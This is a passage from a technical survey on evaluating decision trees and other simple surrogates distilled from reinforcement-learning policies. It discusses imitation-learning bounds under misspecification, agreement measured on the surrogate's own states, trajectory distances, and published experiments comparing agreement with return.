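A small tree can usually only approximate its teacher, so the candidate policies do not include the teacher. This is called *misspecification*. The table shows which of the results still hold under misspecification.

| Result | Covers a small tree? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| H²ε bound | Yes | It holds for any surrogate |
| uHε_S bound | Yes | It holds for any surrogate tested on its own states |
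| DAgger's guarantee of finding a good surrogate | No | It requires a convex training loss |
| Foster and colleagues' bound without the extra H | No | The teacher must be among the candidates |
| Growth of 1.05^H in stable systems | No | It applies to smooth surrogates, and a tree's output jumps |
| Growth of 2^H in unstable systems | Yes, for continuous-action tasks | It applies to any surrogate trained only on teacher episodes |

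DAgger's proof relies on learning methods that exploit a convex loss, which has no misleading local minima. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the loss for decision trees is not convex, so VIPER's repeated rounds are a heuristic. A tree trained this way can still work well, but the evaluator has to test it instead of relying on DAgger's proof.

The proof of 1.05^H growth does not apply to trees, because their outputs can jump, but a tree's errors could still grow that fast.

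Foster and colleagues briefly consider the case without realizability. If the best candidate disagrees with the teacher at a rate ε_apx on the teacher's states, ordinary classification has a loss of order RHε_apx even with unlimited data, and the factor of H is unavoidable in general. They remove H from the bound by measuring the mismatch with the *chi-squared divergence* between whole episodes, but this measure is strict. For a deterministic teacher, the divergence is the average of 1/(the probability the surrogate gives to the teacher's whole sequence of actions), minus 1. A tree that gives the teacher's action 99 per cent probability at each of 500 steps has a divergence of 0.99^−500 − 1, or about 151. The divergence is infinite if the tree gives any of those actions zero probability.

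Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, and give distilling a strong teacher into a weaker student as an example. They show that log-loss training can select a policy whose squared error, measured over whole episodes, is about H times that of the best candidate. For a deterministic teacher, this measure equals φ up to a constant factor. Ignoring constant factors, even if one small tree departs from the teacher in only 0.1 per cent of 500-step episodes, training could select another that departs in half of them.

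Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method based on a sum of step-by-step losses can always avoid the factor of H, and the result extends to some methods that query the teacher during training. However, the proof uses policies with a separate rule for each step, whereas a distilled tree normally applies one rule throughout. In the task constructed for the proof, the best candidate's error is also only 2^−H, so multiplying it by 500 would make no practical difference. A method that compares whole episodes avoids the factor, but it takes too much computation for ordinary use.

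Log loss becomes infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to an action the teacher took. One remedy from Rohatgi and colleagues, which suits distillation well, is to mix a little of the teacher's own probability into the surrogate's during fitting. This can be done whenever the teacher's probabilities are available, but it does not remove the factor of H.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures misspecification by the probability that the best candidate departs from the teacher at least once in an episode, which is φ. For a small tree and a long episode, that probability may be close to 1 even when the tree controls the system well. For example, the simplified Mountain Car policy described earlier almost always reached the goal despite its disagreements with the network. A bound based on disagreement alone could not have predicted this success, because it must also hold for tasks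 where every departure is disastrous.

A small tree has to make some mistakes, so training should steer it towards mistakes that do little harm later in the episode. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, argue that this requires running the learner in the environment, because the teacher's recordings do not show which mistakes lead to further trouble. They separate three sources of error. In a distilled tree, two of these are limited data and CART's one-split-at-a-time search, and the error from both can be reduced. The third is the size limit, which causes error that neither more data nor a better algorithm can remove.

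Starting practice runs from the teacher's states can also waste a small tree's capacity. VIPER's Frozen Lake tree, for example, had leaves for a region it never reached. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a similar problem in a robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can never get there. They suggest starting some practice runs from states that weaker policies visit, since the learner is more likely to reach those itself. They prove that this helps when the added states cover the path of the best policy the learner can carry out, and they confirm the benefit on simulated control and walking tasks, though not with decision trees.

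Foster and colleagues describe another advantage of querying the teacher during training. They constructed a two-step task, which they call somewhat contrived, in which the teacher follows a complicated rule at the first step but any mistake there is easy to correct at the second. A method that learns only from recordings has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction from a few episodes. A tree with few leaves could benefit in the same way by using them to recover from mistakes instead of copying the teacher's exact route, although its action agreement might then be low.

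## Measuring agreement on the states the surrogate visits

Recordings of the teacher leave out the states a surrogate reaches through its own mistakes. To include them, an evaluator measures *surrogate-state agreement*:

1. Start an episode and let the surrogate choose every action.
2. At each step, give the current state to the teacher as well and record the action it would have taken, without carrying that action out.
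3. Repeat for many episodes, then divide the number of matching steps by the total number of steps.

The result estimates A_{d_S}. DAgger collects the same kind of data for training, so the evaluator should run new episodes once the surrogate is final. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) treats agreement on the teacher's states and agreement on the surrogate's states as separate measures of fidelity that diverge under covariate shift.

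### Reading the two figures together

Two deterministic policies given the same starting state and random events follow the same path until they first disagree. Any gap between the two agreement figures therefore comes from what happens after that point. If the true value of one figure is 100 per cent, the true value of the other is too.

| On the teacher's states | On the surrogate's states | Likely explanation |
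|---|---|---|
| High | High | The surrogate stays close to the teacher, or an early mistake has taken it somewhere both policies act alike |
| High | Low | Mistakes lead the surrogate into states it never learned to handle |
| Low | High | The surrogate meets only part of the task, and copies that part well |
| Low | Low | The surrogate follows a different rule, which may still earn a good return |

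The surrogate described earlier that rarely returned to familiar states belongs in the second row, with 99 per cent agreement on the teacher's states and 84.5 per cent on its own. The third row could arise in a video game with several levels. A surrogate might match nearly every move on the first level but make one fatal mistake and never reach the second. Agreement would then be high on its own episodes but lower on the teacher's, which would include later levels where the surrogate plays badly.

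Kappa is worth calculating separately for each set of states, because one action may dominate in one set but not in the other.

### A dead end with 99.8 per cent agreement

Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps and begins in front of two doors. The teacher takes the left door and the surrogate takes the right one, which leads to a dead end. The surrogate pushes against the far wall for the remaining 499 steps, and the teacher would do the same in those states. Surrogate-state agreement is therefore 499/500, or 99.8 per cent, although the two episodes share only the starting state.

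Teacher-state agreement may not reveal the problem either. It is also 99.8 per cent if the surrogate would have copied the teacher perfectly behind the left door.

Something similar happens when a large language model teaches a smaller one. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, had a student model write 1,024 answers to mathematics problems and compared the probabilities that the student and teacher gave to each token. The two probabilities were close for 92.4 per cent of tokens, but only 36 per cent of the answers were correct. Tokens with close probabilities in wrong answers made up 67.8 per cent of all tokens.

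Some of those problems were too hard for the teacher, which solved only 38 per cent on its own. Ma therefore repeated the test on problems the teacher had solved in all four attempts. The student now answered 87 per cent correctly, and close matches in wrong answers fell to 14.8 per cent of all tokens. Even so, every wrong answer consisted mostly of close matches.

Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, explain how this can happen. Once the student's text contains an error or starts repeating itself, the most plausible next token may continue the error or repetition, so the teacher predicts it too. More than 60 per cent of the student texts they examined had a long stretch of close agreement, though correct answers can also have one. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) describes students that produce long, repetitive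 text and become less likely to end their answers, while still agreeing closely with the teacher at each step.

### First disagreements and distances between paths

The *step of first disagreement* reveals the dead end, because the first disagreement occurs at step 1 of 500. An evaluator can report the median of this measure over many episodes and the share of episodes with no disagreement. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of disagreement, the median is step 69.

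An early first disagreement may be harmless, as when two policies cross an open grid in a different order. The evaluator can check this by running both policies from the same start with the same random seed for the environment, then measuring how far apart they are at each step t:

D_t = √[ (1/m) Σ_j ((x_j^S − x_j^T) / σ_j)² ]

Here x_j^S and x_j^T are the values of state variable j at step t in the surrogate's and the teacher's episodes, m is the number of variables, and σ_j is the standard deviation of variable j in the teacher's episodes. Dividing by σ_j keeps variables with large numerical ranges from dominating the distance. The distance rises briefly in the open grid and returns to zero at the goal, but it stays large in the dead end.

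Per-step errors are a poor substitute for this measurement. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) compared the loss at individual tokens with how far the student's and teacher's texts then diverged, and found only a weak positive relationship. Many tokens with a high loss led to little divergence, while some with a moderate loss led to a lot.

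Timing can distort the distance, because a surrogate that drives the teacher's exact route one second late is far from the teacher at every step. Measuring the distance from each surrogate state to the nearest state anywhere in the paired teacher episode removes most of this effect. Some systems also magnify tiny differences between starting states, so the evaluator should run the teacher twice from almost identical starts to see how far the teacher's own paths separate.

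Comparing the two policies' actions at the same time step in separate runs is less useful, and Bewley criticises a study of a car-following controller for doing so. By step 200 the two cars may be in different situations, so different actions don't show that the policies would disagree in the same state.

Episodes can also end at different times. *DreamTest* therefore checks separately whether the actions in its simulated episodes match, whether the states follow the real path, and whether the episode ends at about the right time.

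### Comparing how often each state and action occur

The *state-action distribution*, also called the occupancy measure, gives the share of steps a policy spends in state s taking action a. For a deterministic policy,

ρ(s, a) = d(s) · 1{π(s) = a}

The total variation distance, used earlier for action probabilities, can also compare the teacher's and the surrogate's state-action distributions:

TV = ½ Σ_{s,a} |ρ_T(s, a) − ρ_S(s, a)|

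It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no state-action pairs. The table compares the dead end with a surrogate that copies the teacher until the last step, and with the two-route maze from earlier.

| Case | Surrogate-state agreement | First disagreement | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 99.8% | Step 1 of 500 | 1 |
| One slip at the last step | 99.8% | Step 500 of 500 | 0.002 |
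| Two-route maze | 75% | Step 1 of 4 | 1 |

If each step's reward depends on the state and action and lies between 0 and 1, the two policies' expected returns differ by at most H × TV. This limits the loss to one point for the slip at the last step and 500 points for the dead end. The H²ε bound gives 500 points in both cases.

Bewley suggests the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* as another way to compare the distributions. It averages the KL divergences of ρ_T and ρ_S from their midpoint, so it stays finite even when the distributions do not overlap.

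In continuous tasks, an evaluator cannot list every state, but can train a classifier to tell which policy produced a given state-action pair. With equal numbers of pairs from each policy, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs. A classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time on new episodes therefore shows that TV is at least about 0.6, allowing for sampling error. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the policies agree, because a better classifier might find a difference. If the tree uses a few fixed force levels while the teacher's force varies smoothly, a classifier can identify the tree from its actions alone. The evaluator can then classify the states without the actions and report the action error separately.

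Exact equality of the state-action distributions is a strong result. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove that two policies with the same distribution visit the same states and choose actions with the same probabilities in each of them. The reason is that the distribution determines the policy wherever it is above zero:

π(a|s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s, a′)

Equality therefore implies the same expected return and, for deterministic policies, 100 per cent agreement on both sets of states. It implies nothing about states that neither policy visits. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that a policy can take any action in those states without changing the distribution.

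Comparing how often two policies visit each state is not enough, because they can choose different actions there. For example, a robot that patrols a ring of rooms clockwise and one that patrols it anticlockwise can spend the same amount of time in each room while choosing opposite directions in all of them. Bergerault and colleagues construct a two-player game in which a copy visits each state exactly as often as the original but earns an average of −1 per step instead of the original's 2/3.

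A small tree will rarely achieve exact equality. Bewley warns that when the surrogate has to be simple, bringing the distributions closer may not steadily improve agreement or return.

### Letting each policy lead in turn

These distances show that two policies diverge, but a person inspecting a surrogate also needs to see where. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, developed a method for finding and ranking disagreements between two agents. One agent, the Leader, controls the task while the method queries the other, the Disagreer, at every state. When their actions differ, the following happens:

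1. The simulator saves the state.
2. The Disagreer takes control for a few steps, five in the game Frogger and ten in a highway-driving task, and the method records where it goes.
3. The simulator returns to the saved state and the Leader continues.

After ten episodes, the agents swap roles. This matters because the Leader determines which states come up. When the agents are a teacher and its distilled surrogate, swapping finds disagreements on the states each one visits as Leader.

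To rank the disagreements, Amitai and Amir first rescale each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1:

Q′ = (Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min)

The value of a state is the sum of the two agents' highest Q′ there. The importance of a disagreement is the absolute difference between the values of the last states on the two branches. Suppose the agents' highest Q′ values are 0.9 and 0.8 in the Leader's last state, and 0.3 and 0.4 in the Disagreer's. The importance is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, but both end up in the same place, the importance is zero even if each agent rated the other's choice badly at the time.

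The method shows users the five most important disagreements as video clips, leaving out clips that overlap too much. In a study with 74 people, those who saw these clips picked the better of two Frogger players significantly more often than those who saw separate highlights of each player. A second study, in which 45 people judged the driving styles of highway agents, found a significant advantage for the clips in only one comparison. Neither study tested whether the disagreements ranked most important were the ones that reduced return the most.

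A plain decision tree has no Q-function, so an evaluator would have to value the last states with the teacher's Q-function or with simulated returns. The ranking also puts disagreements at the bottom when the outcomes are equally good, as with the choice of corridor in the two-route maze.

### Predicting the teacher's next several actions

A surrogate can also describe a course of action instead of one decision at a time. In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022), the nodes of the tree are future actions, not tests on the state. The method starts many simulations from the current state, carries out the teacher's action and groups the resulting states by the action the teacher would take next. Each group becomes a branch, and the process repeats until the tree reaches its depth limit or a group becomes too small. To keep the tree narrow, the method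 merges rare actions into other branches when this loses little value according to the teacher's Q-values.

Each node gives the probability that the teacher will follow that sequence of actions and an estimate of the value. An evaluator can check these probabilities by running the teacher in new episodes from the same state. If the tree gives one sequence a 30 per cent chance, the teacher should follow it in about 30 of 100 episodes.

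Mern and colleagues instead measured the return the trees earned when used as policies. In a task where a neural network chose the order in which cities received vaccines, the trees scored 1.6 per cent worse than the network. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, scored 23.0 per cent worse. In a grid world, the trees matched the teacher's performance exactly when moves always succeeded and did 4.4 per cent worse when moves succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

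These scores partly reflect the teacher network's decisions. When a tree acts as a policy, the network still chooses among the actions the tree allows at each step, and in the grid world the network also finished the episode after the tree ended. The trees are therefore better suited to forecasting the network's behaviour than to replacing it. Each tree also covers only the futures from one starting state.

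### When the teacher's answers may be arbitrary

The main objection to measuring agreement on the states the surrogate visits is that the teacher may have learned nothing useful about those states. The teacher's return does not depend on states it never visits, so training may have left its actions there close to arbitrary. A surrogate that disagrees with the teacher in such states may therefore be choosing better actions than one that copies it.

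In *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (2023), Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues found that data from the teacher's successful episodes leaves out regions the teacher has learned to avoid and oversamples others. A good pendulum controller, for example, swings the pendulum up quickly and then spends the rest of the episode near the upright position.

The study compared three sources of training states for trees whose splits test weighted sums of variables. The first was the teacher's episodes, and the second was random points from a box somewhat larger than the region the teacher visited. The third added states that the best tree so far had reached. The teacher supplied the actions in all three cases. The table shows the smallest depth at which a tree solved the task.

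| Task | Teacher's episodes | Random points | Tree's own states added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Pendulum | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Lunar Lander | More than 10 | 2 | 2 |

In Mountain Car, the teacher's policy behaved oddly in some regions its episodes never reached, including one where it accelerated right for no apparent reason. Random sampling included those regions, and Engelhardt and colleagues blame them for the poor results of small trees. By contrast, adding the teacher's actions at states the trees themselves visited was the only approach that solved all seven tasks with trees of depth 10 or less. Many of these states were close to the teacher's usual paths, where its training was more likely to have prepared it.

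How far a teacher's competence extends varies greatly by task. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) took networks trained to play the video game Amidar and started them partway through other players' games. The networks overestimated the value of these states, which is also a reason to be cautious when ranking disagreements by the teacher's Q-values.

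*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) reports a similar test on simulated robots, using states from the successful episodes of independently trained agents. PPO agents controlling the Humanoid robot failed in 3.9 per cent of cases when continuing from their own states, but in 81.6 per cent when taking over from other PPO agents. For Ant, a more stable four-legged robot, the rates were 1.0 and 3.5 per cent. A surrogate trained to copy its teacher will usually stay closer to the teacher's path than an independently trained agent, so the Humanoid figure probably overstates the problem for a good surrogate.

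An evaluator can test the teacher in the same way by letting it take over from a sample of the surrogate's states. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this for language models. It cuts off the student's answer at various points, has the teacher complete it 16 times from each, and counts the correct completions. In a similar experiment, *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher's accuracy fell steadily as the student's part of the answer grew longer.

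The takeover test splits surrogate-state agreement into two figures, one for states from which the teacher recovers and one for states where it fails. Suppose the teacher recovers from 90 per cent of the surrogate's states, and the policies agree in 96 per cent of those but only 36 per cent of the rest. Overall agreement is then 90 per cent, and most of the disagreement comes from states the teacher cannot handle either, so training the surrogate to match it there would probably not improve control. Those mismatches still count if the aim is to predict what the teacher would do, however poorly it performs in those states.

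## Experiments that report both agreement and return

Few studies of distilled policies report both how closely a surrogate matches its teacher and how much return it earns. In those that do, a surrogate that matched its teacher much more closely than another usually earned more return. When two surrogates matched about equally well, the slightly closer one sometimes earned less.

The studies differ in what they copied. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* distilled networks that play two Atari games, and *ReShap* used the same games plus Lunar Lander. *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020) copied hand-written controllers for simulated cars. *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* (Green and Sheppard) fitted trees to the Q-values of networks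 trained on three small control tasks. Dahlin and colleagues distilled networks for Cart Pole, Mountain Car and a racing game.

| Study | Task | Surrogate | Match with the teacher | Result when the surrogate acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReShap* | Lunar Lander, DQN teacher | Decision tree | 78.0% agreement | 45.6% of the teacher's return |
| *ReShap* | Lunar Lander, DQN teacher | Logistic regression | 73.0% agreement | 198.4% of the teacher's return |
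| SILVER paper | Ms. Pac-Man, PPO teacher | Logistic regression | 82.9% agreement | Well below the teacher |
| SILVER paper | Road Runner, DQN teacher | Decision tree | 54.7% agreement | Slightly above the teacher |
| Bewley and colleagues | Traffic | Largest trees | Up to 99.9% agreement | About twice as many failures as medium-sized trees |
| Green and Sheppard | Cart Pole, first teacher | Q-value trees | Median error 1.13 | 15 points of 500 |
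| Green and Sheppard | Cart Pole, second teacher | Q-value trees | Median error 1.34 | 75 points of 500 |
| Dahlin and colleagues | Car racing | Weaker kernel machines | Up to about 60% agreement | Unusable |
| Dahlin and colleagues | Car racing, three tracks | Tree of depth 20 | Over 99% agreement | Equal to the teacher |

### Lower agreement, higher return

*ReShap* recorded 1,000 episodes from each teacher and fitted three kinds of surrogate to all the recorded states: decision trees, logistic regression and linear regression. Logistic regression calculates a weighted sum of the state variables for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Linear regression predicts the action's number and rounds the prediction to the nearest whole number. In Lunar Lander, the surrogates earned the following percentages of their teachers' returns.

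| Teacher's training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

With the DQN teacher, the tree agreed more often than logistic regression but earned less than a quarter of the return. A surrogate's return differs from its teacher's by the total effect of its disagreements, so the tree's disagreements must have lost points overall, while logistic regression's disagreements gained points. The experiment therefore supports the explanation that a surrogate can do better than its teacher, but it does not show in which states the points were gained or lost.

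The DQN teacher was also one of the weaker teachers, which left room to improve on its score. Lunar Lander counts as solved at 200 points, which logistic regression would reach only if the teacher earned at least 101. If the teacher had earned 50 points, the tree would have earned 23 and logistic regression 99, both too few to land well.

*ReShap* does not report which policy visited the states used to measure agreement. A decision tree grown without a size limit matches the teacher's action in nearly every training state, so the 78.0 per cent agreement must have been measured on other states or with a size-limited tree. If the teacher visited the states used for the measurement, the figure does not cover the states the tree reached after its own mistakes. Drift into unfamiliar states could then explain the tree's low return, but the experiment did not test this.

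*ReShap* attributes linear regression's crashes to errors that accumulate over an episode, but the way the actions are numbered is a simpler possible cause. Lunar Lander numbers its actions 0 for doing nothing, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. If the left and right engines are equally likely in some group of similar states, the regression predicts their average, 2, and fires the main engine. This mistake could crash the lander even without much accumulated error.

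The Atari results show smaller differences. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees' returns were almost exactly the same as those of their PPO and DQN teachers, while logistic regression reached 74.1 and 87.1 per cent of the teachers' returns. In Road Runner, the trees reached 102.7 and 98.9 per cent, and logistic regression reached 107.0 and 90.5 per cent. Excluding the single-action A2C teachers leaves four informative pairs of teacher and game.

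### Surrogates fitted to a few boundary states

The SILVER paper fitted its surrogates to far fewer states. For each recorded state, it calculated how much each input contributed to the teacher's choice. It then grouped these lists of contributions into as many clusters as there were actions. For every pair of clusters, it picked one state about equally far from both centres and labelled it with the teacher's action. These states made up the whole training set, which had 36 states for Ms. Pac-Man (nine actions) and 153 for Road Runner (18 actions).

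In Ms. Pac-Man, logistic regression reached 82.9 per cent agreement with its PPO teacher but played noticeably worse. Its formulas cover only four of the nine actions. If the teacher chooses one of those four most of the time, high agreement may be weak evidence that the formulas reproduce its policy. Kappa would show this, but the paper reports only plain agreement.

In Road Runner, the tree copied from the DQN teacher matched only 54.7 per cent of the teacher's actions but achieved a slightly higher return. If this small advantage is real, at least some of the tree's different choices were improvements. The others may have had effects similar to the teacher's choices, which is plausible in a game with 18 combinations of joystick and button.

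The two results come from different games, teachers and kinds of surrogate, so they do not show that lower agreement leads to higher return. In each, however, agreement was a poor guide to the score. Dmitruka and Freivalds's power-grid controllers, described earlier, give a cleaner comparison because both surrogates copied the same teacher. Their agreement with the teacher differed by 15 points, but their rewards were almost equal.

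Both papers clip each reward in the Atari games to −1, 0 or 1, a common way to stabilise training. Unless the researchers turned clipping off for testing, the return counts how often the player scored, so eating a ghost counts the same as eating a pellet. A surrogate could then match its teacher's return and still have a much lower game score.

### Driving trees with 99.9 per cent accuracy

Bewley and colleagues simulated 11 cars that shared a track and had to avoid one another at junctions. At each step, a controller chose one of five levels of acceleration. One hand-written controller was a decision tree with 39 leaves, so a tree could copy it exactly. No finite tree can exactly reproduce the other, which adjusted its acceleration in proportion to an error signal.

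The researchers generated 308 candidate variables, such as the distance to the next junction, and trained on 125,000 examples from five tracks. They grew a large tree for each controller, cut it back in stages and tested it at six sizes. The smallest trees averaged over 90 per cent accuracy on held-out data, and the second smallest averaged over 95 per cent. Accuracy for the second controller never rose above about 97.5 per cent.

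They then let the trees drive for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps on each track and counted collisions and traffic jams. Medium-sized trees failed less often than the largest trees, which had reached 99.9 per cent accuracy. Bewley later described the medium-sized trees as about twice as effective at avoiding crashes and cited this as evidence that fidelity and performance do not correspond.

There were too few failures to compare the trees' safety reliably. Apart from the smallest trees, copies of the first controller averaged one or two failures per 100 episodes, and copies of the second averaged three or four. If two equally safe trees had 15 failures between them over all five tracks, the split would be 10 to 5 or more uneven about 30 per cent of the time. Choosing the best of several tree sizes after seeing the results makes such a difference even more likely.

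Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees with fewer leaves change acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly. They did not count the changes, and they say the reason is not immediately clear. They also did not measure agreement on the states the trees visited, so the experiment cannot rule out drift.

Less accurate trees generally failed more often, except among trees that matched the controller in more than 95 per cent of states. Trees that received no information about junctions and trees trained only on the smallest track had lower accuracy and drove very badly.

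Bewley also cites trees that Coppens and colleagues distilled for a Mario game in 2019. The trees' reward levelled off about 30 per cent below the teacher's and did not improve when their depth rose from 6 to 7. Bewley gives no agreement figures, so it is unclear whether agreement kept rising between those depths while reward did not.

### Close Q-values and poor play

Green and Sheppard built a separate tree for each action. Each leaf contains a linear formula that predicts the teacher's Q-value, and the surrogate takes the action with the highest prediction. They use "fidelity" to mean the median error in predicted Q-values, not action agreement.

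For each task, they saved one network when it first reached a target return and another after at least 1,000 more training episodes. They then added random noise to the Q-values and measured how much each network could tolerate before its return fell. The network that tolerated more noise is called "robust" below. The table gives the median return per episode and other results for trees after both kinds of pruning in the study.

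| Task | Teacher | Q-value error | Trees' return | Teacher's return | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Less robust | 1.13 | 15 | 500 | 21 |
| Cart Pole | Robust | 1.34 | 75 | 500 | 21 |
| Mountain Car | Less robust | 138 | −200 | −147 | −200 |
| Mountain Car | Robust | 462 | −154 | −141 | −200 |
| Acrobot | Less robust | 25.3 | −397 | −78 | −500 |
| Acrobot | Robust | 21.6 | −348 | −75 | −500 |

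In Cart Pole and Mountain Car, the trees with the smaller Q-value error performed no better than random actions. In Acrobot, a task in which a two-part arm must swing up to a target height, smaller error coincided with higher return.

The errors are hard to compare between teachers. A Mountain Car policy loses one point per step, and the networks used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true Q-value can be lower than −100. Median errors of 138 and 462 mean that the trees' predictions, the teachers' values or both were outside the possible range. An error that is the same for all three actions does not change which action the tree chooses.

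Comparing results for the same teacher avoids this problem of scale. For the less robust Cart Pole teacher, pruning cut the error from 3.30 to 1.13, while the return fell from 19.4 to 15.2 points. For the robust teacher, pruning reduced the error from 1.60 to 1.34 and raised the return from 53.9 to 74.9.

Green and Sheppard suggest that their trees led the agent into states where the less robust teachers had not learned a good policy. They did not record which states the trees visited, so this remains a guess. The noise test supports another explanation at least as strongly. It selects teachers whose decisions survive errors in their Q-values, and a tree's prediction errors are also errors in those values. Such teachers would therefore be easier to copy even if the tree never left familiar states. Each task had only one pair of teachers, so the difference could also come from something else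 about the two networks.

### Continuous actions

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested surrogates on nine tasks with continuous actions, including Mountain Car, Lunar Lander and simulated robots. Their method, ORCAID, divides the states by testing weighted sums of variables and fits a linear formula in each region. They compared it with ordinary trees and two other rule-learning methods, Cubist and RuleFit, and ran every surrogate for 1,000 episodes.

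The methods ranked similarly by mean squared error and by return. ORCAID and Cubist generally had the lowest errors and the highest returns. Ordinary trees and RuleFit usually had larger errors, and on some tasks they earned less than 75 per cent of the teacher's return. In some cases, a lower error did not bring a higher return, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute to small deviations that compound over an episode.

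This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not compare the error on the teacher's states with the error on the surrogate's states. Every method also had DAgger rounds, which should have reduced drift. In one task, a cart balances two poles joined end to end, and the researchers note that small changes in action can upset the balance. Harmful errors and drift are hard to separate in this task because a slightly wrong push lowers the return through the states it leads to.

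A further experiment tested whether departing from the teacher could help. The researchers mirrored some of the surrogate's rules, so that a rule for leaning left also applied to leaning right, and used them to override the teacher in part of the state space. With ORCAID's rules, the largest gains were 5.0 per cent in the two-pole task and 4.2 per cent in Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. These gains support the idea that some disagreements improve on the teacher, but they are the highest from many random attempts, so luck probably accounts for part of them. The Pendulum and Mountain Car teachers were already optimal, so no rule could improve them.

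### Tasks where agreement predicted return

The clearest evidence that agreement can predict return comes from Dahlin and colleagues' work on Mountain Car. They distilled a teacher that averaged −154 points into ordinary trees and *soft trees* of depths 2 to 9. A soft tree replaces each yes-or-no test with a probability of taking the right branch, which depends on a weighted sum of all the variables.

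For ordinary trees, agreement on the grid rose steadily with depth, and trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly beat the teacher's return. This alone would be weak evidence that agreement predicts return, since larger trees might improve on both measures independently. The soft trees give a better test because their agreement peaked at depth 5 and fell in deeper trees. The depth-5 tree also had the best return among soft trees. By contrast, the error in returns from different starting states rose slightly for ordinary trees as their play improved.

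Dahlin and colleagues based their conclusion that agreement was the better predictor on plots of 16 trees copied from one teacher, and did not calculate a correlation. The task also suits a grid because it has only two state variables.

In Cart Pole, agreement and return barely varied among the ordinary trees, so the comparison was much less informative. Among the soft trees, neither agreement nor the error in returns from different starts was clearly related to performance.

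The racing experiment compared trees with *kernel machines*, which choose an action by measuring how similar the current image is to stored training images. With a low penalty for training mistakes, kernel machines agreed with the teacher on at most about 60 per cent of held-out frames and could not drive usefully. With a higher penalty, they reached 100 per cent agreement and matched the teacher. Trees needed a depth of 16 to match the teacher on a single track and a depth of 20 on the set of three tracks, where agreement exceeded 99 per cent.

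Poor agreement went with poor driving in these results, but there are no results between 60 and 100 per cent agreement to show how much is enough. The result at 100 per cent was also close to guaranteed, because every lap had the same start. A surrogate that copied every action in a recorded lap would repeat that lap, provided the simulator behaved the same way each time.

### Correlations across dozens of driving models

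Studies of self-driving cars offer larger samples. They examine whether errors on recorded data, called offline metrics, predict how well a model drives. The models are neural networks that imitate a scripted expert driver, so the studies provide evidence about imitation in general, not about distilled trees.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks in the driving simulator CARLA. The networks predicted only the steering angle, while the expert supplied the throttle and brake. The researchers saved each network at up to 11 stages of training and correlated its steering error with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. Ignoring the sign, a correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

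The correlation between mean squared error and driving success was only 0.39 when the error was measured on recordings of normal expert driving from a forward-facing camera. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included steering disturbances and the expert's recoveries, and to 0.77 when cameras facing 30 degrees to either side were added. Those cameras show roughly what a car sees when it points the wrong way, so the improvement supports the drift explanation and shows that errors away from the expert's usual path add information about driving.

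Networks with similar average errors can drive very differently. In the unfamiliar town, two networks each had a mean squared error of 0.0066, but one completed 56 per cent of its trips and the other 4 per cent. In another pair with similar errors, one network drove well while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The steering record of the network that crashed contained a large, brief error during a turn. This supports the explanation that some errors do much more harm than others, because a momentary mistake barely affects an average over hours of driving.

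Codevilla and colleagues also tried other error measures. The one closest to action agreement sorts each steering command into left, straight or right and counts mismatches. Its correlation with success was 0.65 on the forward-camera recordings. A similar measure, which counts errors larger than a set fraction of the expert's steering angle, reached 0.64. Weighting errors by the car's speed did not help.

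Seven years later, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison on harder routes. They tested 82 models on 36 routes that averaged 1.5 kilometres and included other traffic. Each model controlled both speed and steering. The driving score was the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.

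| Offline metric | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Mismatches between left, straight and right | 0.22 |
| Errors above a fraction of the expert's steering angle | 0.56 |
| Best earlier metric | 0.61 |
| Errors weighted by the model's uncertainty | 0.69 |

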